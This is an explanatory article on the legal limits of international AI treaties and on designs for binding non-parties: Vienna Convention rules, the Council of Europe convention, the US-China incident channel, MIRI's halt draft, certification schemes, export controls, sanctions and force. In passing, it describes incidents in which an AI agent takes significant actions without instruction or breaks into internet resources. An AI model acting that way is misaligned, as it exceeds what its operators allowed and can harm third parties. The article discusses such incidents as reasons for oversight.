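# Territorial limits of international AI treaties, and why agreements are renegotiated when the balance of power shifts

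## What a treaty binds, and which AI agreements exist

An international AI treaty is a written agreement in which states accept legal duties about the development or use of artificial intelligence. Governments have long used treaties to limit weapons and phase out dangerous chemicals, and some researchers and politicians now want them for AI. Two features of treaties make them difficult to apply to AI. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, mostly on their own territory, but much of what goes into an AI system easily crosses borders. A treaty also contains terms that its members could accept when they signed, but their relative strength keeps changing afterwards.

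A company makes an AI model through a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. "Compute" means computing power, which is mostly the chips. An inspector could visit the buildings that house the chips, but a customer in another country can rent them. The finished set of numbers, called the model weights, is a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model in any country. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day, and most of the companies that train them are American or Chinese.

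The balance of power is the relative ability of states to get what they want without an agreement. In AI it depends on chips, engineers, electricity and the quality of a country's best models. Two states that regard each other as equals might both accept a cap on training runs. If one later pulls ahead, it gives up more under the same cap than the other does, so it has a reason to ask for new terms.

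### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for treaties. It entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though the State Department accepts many of its provisions as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. Governments have concluded binding treaties called protocols, pacts and accords, and have given equally formal titles to documents with no legal force.

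A state usually consents to a treaty in stages. First, a representative signs the text, which for most treaties with many members signals support without committing the state to the rules. The state then completes its own domestic procedure and ratifies the treaty, formally declaring its consent to be bound. In the United States, the president needs the agreement of two thirds of the senators present to ratify. The treaty enters into force later, normally once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it. A state is a party only if it has consented to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. A state that never joined, or that has left, is called a non-party.

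Under Article 18, a signatory that has not ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, unless the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the first AI treaty, describes signature as less than full legal commitment but more than a gesture for show. That seems about right, though a signatory that carries on as before will rarely breach the Article 18 duty.

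Three rules of the Vienna Convention matter for everything that follows.

Article 26 requires each party to perform a treaty in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. If a government promises to license large training runs and its parliament then refuses to pass the licensing law, the state is still in breach.

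Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party across its entire territory, unless the treaty or the circumstances show a different intention. By default, a party's obligations therefore apply in every province where it has data centres. Article 29 leaves open whether a treaty covers conduct abroad, so drafters who want a party to control what its companies do in other countries have to write that duty into the text.

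Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Suppose two countries agree to cap training runs, and a company from one of them rents chips in a third country and exceeds the cap there. The third country has not breached the agreement. Whether the company has broken the law depends on what its home state has enacted and whether that applies abroad.

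### Why companies and courts are out of reach

The companies that train frontier models are not states and cannot become parties to a treaty of this kind. A treaty reaches them through jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make rules for people and things and its separate power to enforce them. Each state promises the other parties that it will impose a rule, then passes a law, and a regulator applies that law to the companies within its reach. In some countries judges apply certain treaty provisions directly, but only because the national constitution gives the provisions that effect. If a state fails to pass the law it promised, the other parties have a complaint against the state and usually none against the company.

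A state's power to make laws also reaches further than its power to enforce them. A legislature can pass a law about what its companies do overseas, but its inspectors cannot enter an overseas data centre without the host government's permission.

No authority above the states makes up for this. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, hears a case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto the order. Any treaty on frontier AI would need to bind both countries, so a drafter should assume that neither the court nor the Council will enforce it. The other parties would have to respond to a violation themselves, for example by suspending their own obligations or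 cutting off trade, and how much that hurts the violator depends on the balance of power.

### The Council of Europe's convention

One text on AI is legally a treaty open to states around the world, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. LexBlog reported that the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day, along with seven other states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in October 2026. The signatories include Canada and Japan but not China.

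Ratification has been slow. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October. The Council of Europe's November list, whose latest entry is dated 9 November, shows no further ratifications.

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. At least two more member states and one other signatory of any kind must still ratify. Even if all three had ratified in the second half of November 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 March 2027. In December 2026 it therefore binds nobody as a treaty in force. The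 United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

Portfolio.hu, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, attributes the slow ratification partly to the ordinary burden of parliamentary votes and legal reviews, and partly to a more political motive. Governments already gain some reputation from signing the first binding AI treaty, while its entry into force would start the work of a Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the text and monitor how members apply it. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a text with the form of binding law that so far works mainly as a signal. The political explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about motives, and slow ratification is common even among treaties that nobody finds threatening.

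Even if the convention enters into force, it would cover little of a frontier training run. In its proposal that the EU join, the European Commission (2025) explained that the convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run happens before release, so most of it would be excluded. The convention also does not cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit.

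Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes this as a blanket exemption for any type of entity. A private contractor that builds models for an intelligence service would presumably benefit from it too.

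The treatment of companies is more complicated. Under Article 3, in the wording that the Council of Europe published, a party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity the party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's object and purpose, and it must declare how it will do so. Overheid.nl reproduces three such declarations:

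- Norway undertakes to apply the convention's main chapters to private actors.
- The EU undertakes the same for private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union, and will do it through its own AI Act.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not list.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects that exemptions for most private-sector activity will limit the convention's effect. "Exemptions" slightly overstates the gap, since no party may ignore private companies entirely. But a party that chooses Ukraine's option decides for itself what counts as doing enough about them, and another party would find it hard to prove a breach. For companies in the EU, the convention adds little to an existing law.

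The same declarations show how parties can displace the default rule in Article 29. The EU and Ukraine both used a clause of the convention that lets a party specify its territory. The EU limits the convention to the territories where the EU treaties apply. Until it regains full control, Ukraine excludes the land that Russia occupies, since a government can hardly be responsible for data centres it cannot enter.

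The Conference of the Parties would not be a court and could not impose sanctions, as Portfolio.hu notes. Over time it might build shared expectations of what the convention requires, which has some value in human rights law, where governments do respond to criticism. But this would not help one party find out whether another was secretly training a forbidden model, and the convention does not forbid any model on grounds of size or capability.

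### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two states that matter most for frontier AI, have taken a smaller step. At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, they announced a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers usually use the phrase for a system far more capable than any human.

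ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts that the two governments published. The White House described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council described a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". Both accounts say the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a bilateral channel for incidents. Neither passage limits what either country may build or gives either country a way to check on the other. On this wording, the arrangement is political, and either government could let it lapse without breaking a treaty.

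The leaders also did not present it as the start of arms control. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position. In his own remarks, which differed in tone, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control.

By mid-November the channel was still a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the channel was meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.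 Whether the November exchange took place, and with what result, remains unconfirmed.

A government can't use such a channel to warn of an incident that its companies haven't reported to it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group argued that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

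The US federal part of that system is voluntary so far. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. A week earlier, the White House had asked companies to disclose incidents immediately.

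The threshold is also undecided. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a server and did little damage would meet only Triolo's test. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might readily report an accident, but it seems unlikely to report its own attack.

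Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, judged that the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the balance of power is already shaping what the two countries will agree to, before there is any treaty to renegotiate. McGuire still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

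### Declarations and pledges

A political declaration is a statement by governments or their leaders that creates no legal duty. The most ambitious one on this subject is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at the launch, but the statement stayed open for others to join.

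The leaders asked AI companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together once AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Verification here means the methods one party uses to check that another follows the rules.

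A serious treaty would need these things, and the Call supplies none of them. It creates no institution and defines no threshold. It may well matter as a record of who might join a negotiation, but a government that endorsed it in September could do nothing afterwards without breaking any law.

A company pledge is even further from a treaty, because it creates no obligations between states. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* on 10 November that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the French president's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacks enforcement power. The US president and six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is still not an agreement between states,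 and NDTV Profit reported that month that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Pledges can have legal consequences. A company that advertises safety it does not deliver can be liable under national law on misleading statements. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, and the courts have yet to decide. But these are American officials applying American law, and a foreign government that had relied on a company's pledge would gain no rights from it under international law.

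As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force both limits the development of frontier AI and provides a way to verify that limit. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of the largest models, but it is one bloc's law, and most of those developers are based elsewhere. More restrictive texts exist only as proposals, such as the halt agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, has drafted.

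## Deciding which states must join, and how to treat those that do not

An AI treaty can work without most of the world's states, as long as no state outside it can build what it forbids. To find the smallest workable membership, a drafter can estimate how long each intended party would need to reach the forbidden capability if it stayed out and the others refused to help it. A state that would need a few months has to be a party, while one that would need twenty years can join later.

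### The states a limit cannot do without

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), roughly estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach the 2025 frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left everyone else free, the next closest developer would probably reach it in a couple of years. Nobody knows how far superintelligence is beyond that frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, also concludes that an effective treaty needs both countries.

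Test scores from September 2026 fit that view. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one Intelligence Index, gave its top score of 58 to Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic. SiliconANGLE reported that month that Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44.

It is harder to say which countries host the chips, because no public inventory exists. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total and ended in March 2025, so these shares are approximate and miss much of the later construction. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft, argues in a post on non-parties that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips must join. By that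 test, the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building a huge data centre campus, matters more than many states with larger armies and economies.

Chip production is much more concentrated. As Scher and colleagues described the supply chain in 2025, Nvidia, an American company, designed the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan had around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants could run the process used for most AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies, in South Korea and the United States, dominated the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China had begun to build its own supply chain and already produced some notable AI chips.

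The core members would be the United States and China. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea also matter because they control supplies that nobody can replace quickly. A supplier might restrict its exports without joining, as the Dutch government has done by keeping ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China for years with no AI treaty in place. But a government can reverse an export policy more easily than a treaty commitment.

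Taiwan could hardly sign an AI treaty alongside China, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

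Drafters can write the minimum membership into the clause on entry into force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required ratification by all 44 states it listed by name, which gave each a veto, and it has never entered into force. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States and China, and by other states that together hold a set share of the world's AI chips. Measuring that share would be difficult because the data are poor.

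### How an outsider's hurdle falls

A membership list that works this year may not work in three years, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose training a model with a given capability takes 10,000 chips today. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years it takes 10,000 / *g*^*t* of the same chips to reach that capability in a training run of the same length.

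| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 1,110 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | about 280 | 3.6 |
| 16-fold | about 40 | 2.3 |

The last column uses 16 chips because the MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 Nvidia H100s, or equivalent hardware, without monitoring. The middle column matters for finding a hidden project, because detection depends on cluster size. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult. Even at the slowest rate in the table, two years is therefore enough to move a project from the easy range to the uncertain one.

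Scher and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) for the 3-fold rate. The paper estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to yearly gains of roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so 6-fold lies just above it and 16-fold far above it. The paper's data end in 2023 and measure how well a model predicts text, so they miss gains from later methods that train models to reason through a problem.

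Faster rates are worth planning for because progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credited a single invention, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), with a 7.2-fold saving. If a similar invention arrived in an otherwise ordinary year, that year's gain would exceed 16-fold. Sustaining 16-fold for two years would take two such inventions, which seems unlikely, but a treaty meant to last for decades has to remain workable after one such invention.

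Other factors would slow outsiders down. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that can't buy new ones has a shrinking stock. The rate was also measured while thousands of well-funded researchers were experimenting on large clusters and often publishing what they found. If a treaty stopped most of them from doing such research, outsiders would have fewer results to copy. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That may be right, but it depends on the research ban holding, and a research ban is much harder to police than a ban on large data centers.

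A state outside the treaty may not need to train a model from scratch, because anyone can download the weights of open-weight models, and no treaty can recall the copies. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had openly released many of them.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2024 that the best open models had matched the scores of the best closed ones 5 to 22 months later, depending on the test. In 2025, using a combined index, it put the average lag at about three months. The 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro does not convert directly into months, but it gives little reason to think that open models have caught up. It is safest for a drafter to assume that on the day a limit takes effect,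 every non-party already has a model that was at the frontier within the past year or two. A cap on training can stop non-parties from going much further, but they will still have the models they have already downloaded.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The MIRI draft is the most detailed proposal for a strict limit. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. The authors expect this research to take a long time, possibly decades, and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign.

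Each party would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so the ceiling was below the frontier even then. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of models that existed before the agreement could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Parties would also restrict research into better training methods, since the efficiency gains described above would otherwise allow more capable models to be trained under the ceiling. Within 120 days, they would move all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors can monitor.

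An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. Either country could veto the decisions of the coalition's technical body, and the Council could amend the agreement's text by consensus without asking the other parties. This suits the two states that any limit has to include, but it gives a middle-sized country little reason to join beyond access to chips and fear of the alternative.

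Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would spread power more widely. Each party would have one vote in a conference that elects ten members of a 15-seat council, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats. Russia, Britain and France would have guaranteed seats, while the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make parts that almost nobody else can, would have to win elections.

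Under the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties face a presumption of denial, and even sales of advanced chips not meant for AI need authorisation. Non-parties could still rent computing power inside the coalition, where its use would be monitored, though Scher and colleagues note that parties could ban that too.

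If denial fails, the draft authorises "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, that is developing superintelligence or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime.

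A party can act without the Council's approval, and the Council judges afterwards whether the action was necessary and proportionate. One weakness of this review is that the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

### Certifying jurisdictions instead

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a milder design in which an International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify states whose laws and regulators meet them. National regulators would oversee companies, so that foreign inspectors see fewer trade secrets. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states.

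Scholefield and colleagues report that the certification scheme uses the same 10^24 FLOP threshold as the MIRI draft. A company needs a licence to cross it under the certification scheme, whereas the MIRI draft prohibits crossing it. The certification scheme also excludes military and intelligence systems, which Trager and colleagues expected to need separate and slower negotiations. A state could therefore hold a valid certificate while its army trained a model that no civilian company could get a licence for.

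A halt and a certification scheme also differ in the fewest members they need to work. A halt must include every state that could build the forbidden system, while a certification scheme needs enough large markets that exporters can't accept being shut out. This makes the European Union nearly indispensable to certification, even though it trains few frontier models. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the scheme by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start it and let trade rules draw in the rest.

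Punishing a violator normally burdens the state that does it, so each state would prefer that others did it. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state which keeps trading freely with uncertified countries risks losing its own certificate. States would then have to organise to avoid enforcement. They admit that this also creates a danger, because the departure of one key market could set off a cascade of others.

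Existing regimes are somewhat encouraging. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country's safety oversight falls below international standards. The Financial Action Task Force grades national rules against money laundering and lists weak performers, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures show that governments changed their rules but not whether criminals laundered less money. An AI regime would face the same problem, and a government that wanted certification without accepting the limits might well pass a good law and enforce it weakly.

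### Benefits and trade bans

The gentlest way to deal with a state outside the treaty is to make joining attractive. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and technical help for poorer countries, which would find monitoring expensive. Trager and colleagues would let the international organisation monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do it.

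The Montreal Protocol suggests that offering to help with the costs of a treaty can persuade reluctant states to join. In 1990 its parties agreed on a fund to pay developing countries for the switch to safer chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had objected to the cost.

A legal drawback of offering benefits is that states can come to claim them as rights. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and governments suspected of seeking a bomb have invoked it to defend technology that would also help them build one. Drafters can limit this by making each benefit conditional on compliance. A strategic drawback is that a state could join, use the benefits to build up its industry, and then leave. Scher and colleagues address this by proposing tighter controls on goods that last longer. Parties could buy chips with a presumption of approval,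 because chips are useful for only a few years, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus. Remote access to a cluster abroad is safer still, since the host can switch it off.

Trade bans penalize states that stay out of a treaty. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and, after an amendment, exports to them from 1993. It also covered products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Every UN member state eventually joined. The ban probably helped bring them in, particularly manufacturing exporters such as South Korea, but so did the fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes, and no one can cleanly separate the effects. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or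 finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

The usual legal objection is that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid members from discriminating among one another. Trager and colleagues reply that the rules contain exceptions for protecting life and for essential security interests, and that a measure based on an agreed international standard would probably pass the WTO's test of necessity. That test depends partly on how much the measure contributes to its goal and whether a less restrictive one is reasonably available. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on details nobody has drafted, and a ban that exempted a favoured ally would be much harder to defend.

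The difficulty of enforcement seems a more serious objection. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but a car part designed with an unlicensed AI model looks like any other car part. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem when Article 4 asked them to consider banning products made with the controlled chemicals but not containing them. In 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. A trade rule for AI would be easier to enforce on AI services sold directly, such as access to a model over the internet, than on everything made with the help of AI.

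Article 4 also let parties trade with a non-party that could show it followed the rules. An AI treaty could use the same exception for Taiwan.

### Export controls and smuggling

Export controls deny a state the means to build something, whether or not it agrees with the treaty. During the Cold War, Western states coordinated controls on exports of nuclear materials, munitions and semiconductors to the communist bloc. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times.

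Smugglers have got around these controls on a large scale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The total is uncertain because smugglers hide their trade, but even the lowest estimate would be enough chips for the 10,000-chip project in the example above.

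However, those chips went to many buyers, so a secret project would have to collect enough of them in one place or link them together. The controls have also made chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but Scher and colleagues estimate that these developers stayed within about six months of the frontier. Export controls have only modestly slowed China, a large, rich and technically advanced country.

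Export controls on chips might work better under a treaty. China has been the main destination for smuggled chips, but under the MIRI draft it would be a party, with its own reasons to keep chips from reaching countries outside the treaty. Those countries would have smaller economies and far less experience making chips. Monitors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, whereas today's controls rely mostly on sellers' paperwork and later investigation.

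China challenged the American controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States answered that the controls concern national security and that the WTO has no power to review such matters. Other governments consider that claim too broad, but a state that wants to keep its controls has had little trouble doing so. A strategic objection is that denying a country AI hardware encourages it to build its own industry, as China is doing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, because the technology is so complex. That argument is persuasive for the next several years but less so over decades, and an outsider with efficient enough training methods wouldn't need state-of-the-art hardware.

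### Binding everyone through the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose duties even on states that have not joined a treaty, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. The main precedent is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. It requires every state, including those that never joined the NPT, to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to maintain border and export controls on related materials.

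Most governments have since reported to the Council on their laws, and many have passed new ones, though some enforce them much better than others. The resolution does not forbid governments to have such weapons themselves. A similar resolution on AI could require all states to license large clusters and control chip exports, which would help against companies and criminals that look for a lax jurisdiction. It would not stop a government's own project unless the Council went well beyond the 2004 model.

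Several governments, including India and Pakistan, objected in 2004 that the Charter set up the Council to deal with particular crises, not to legislate for the world. Supporters replied that the spread of such weapons is itself a threat to peace, which allows the Council to impose binding measures. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour despite its doubts, which gave the supporters' argument some weight.

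The veto is the larger obstacle. Trager and colleagues reject referral to the Security Council as a routine method of enforcement because it is too political and too slow. A resolution aimed at states outside the treaty is still more plausible than one against the United States or China. If those two had already agreed on a treaty, any veto of the resolution would probably come from Russia, Britain or France. The Council is therefore more useful for extending an agreement between the great powers to other states than for reaching one.

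### Sanctions

Sanctions go further, since they can cut a state off from trade and finance unrelated to AI. Their record against nuclear weapons programmes is mixed. Security Council sanctions on Iran preceded a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme and ended most of the sanctions. Sanctions on North Korea, which began after its 2006 nuclear test, did not stop its programme. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists North Korea as a good example of how to treat an outsider, but Scher and colleagues, from the same team, more accurately concede that the consequences were not enough to change its course.

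States are generally free to stop trading with a country unless they have promised otherwise. Measures that punish third countries for trading with the target are more contested, though a Security Council resolution removes most of the doubt about legality.

Sanctions also weaken when the states that impose them stop cooperating. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The best argument that sanctions could work better against AI projects is that training depends on a continuing supply of foreign chips, so a chip embargo can hurt a project directly, while broad sanctions mostly hurt the population, which its rulers may tolerate.

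### Force

Scher and colleagues present several past attacks by states on weapons programmes as precedents. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built together, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Force can set a programme back, but Iran still had facilities to bomb fifteen years after Stuxnet, so the sabotage had delayed its programme without ending it.

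The legal objection is strong. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers accept earlier action when an attack is imminent. The MIRI draft goes further by permitting action when a state is about to start *developing* superintelligence, possibly years before anything resembling an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone and might leave no time to respond later.

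Governments that accept this reasoning still can't settle the legal question by treaty. The draft's parties would agree not to treat proper Protective Actions as aggression, but their agreement can't take away a non-party's rights. The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties where obligations conflict. Security Council authorisation would solve the legal problem, and a coalition led by two permanent members would start with two of the votes it needs.

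A strike on a data centre might start a war, and a coalition would hesitate to bomb a state with nuclear weapons. The strike might also fail, since model weights can be copied to another site in advance. The paper's answer is that an explicit threat should make a strike less likely, because a government that expects to lose its data centre has less reason to build it. That argument holds for large, visible sites but weakens as the computing cluster needed gets smaller. A coalition that bombed a building on a mistaken suspicion would also lose support quickly.

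### Full membership and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Supporters of a halt hope that nearly every country will eventually join, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team's ideal is adherence at least equal to that of the NPT, which has 191 parties. The NPT took a long time to reach that number. China and France, two of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. One of its successes was South Africa, which dismantled a small arsenal and joined in 1991. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been.

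India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them but does not confirm it. They stayed out because joining would have meant giving up the option of a bomb, which each considered necessary against its neighbours. The disadvantages of staying out have not always lasted. In 2008, India obtained an exemption from international nuclear trade rules without joining the treaty.

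North Korea, by contrast, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

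These four states are about 2% of the world's countries but four of its nine nuclear powers. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of how well a treaty restrains a dangerous activity, because the states that most want to do what it forbids have the strongest reason to stay out. An AI treaty could be ratified by 190 countries and have little effect on frontier training, because none of them would have trained a frontier model anyway.

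Whether four states outside an AI treaty would be tolerable depends on what one thinks the treaty has to prevent. The world has lived with additional nuclear powers, partly because deterrence works among them. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built by anyone could kill everybody, so by their standard even a record like the NPT's would be a failure. Someone who expects AI to cause serious but recoverable harm can accept a treaty that leaves out a few states but slows them down.

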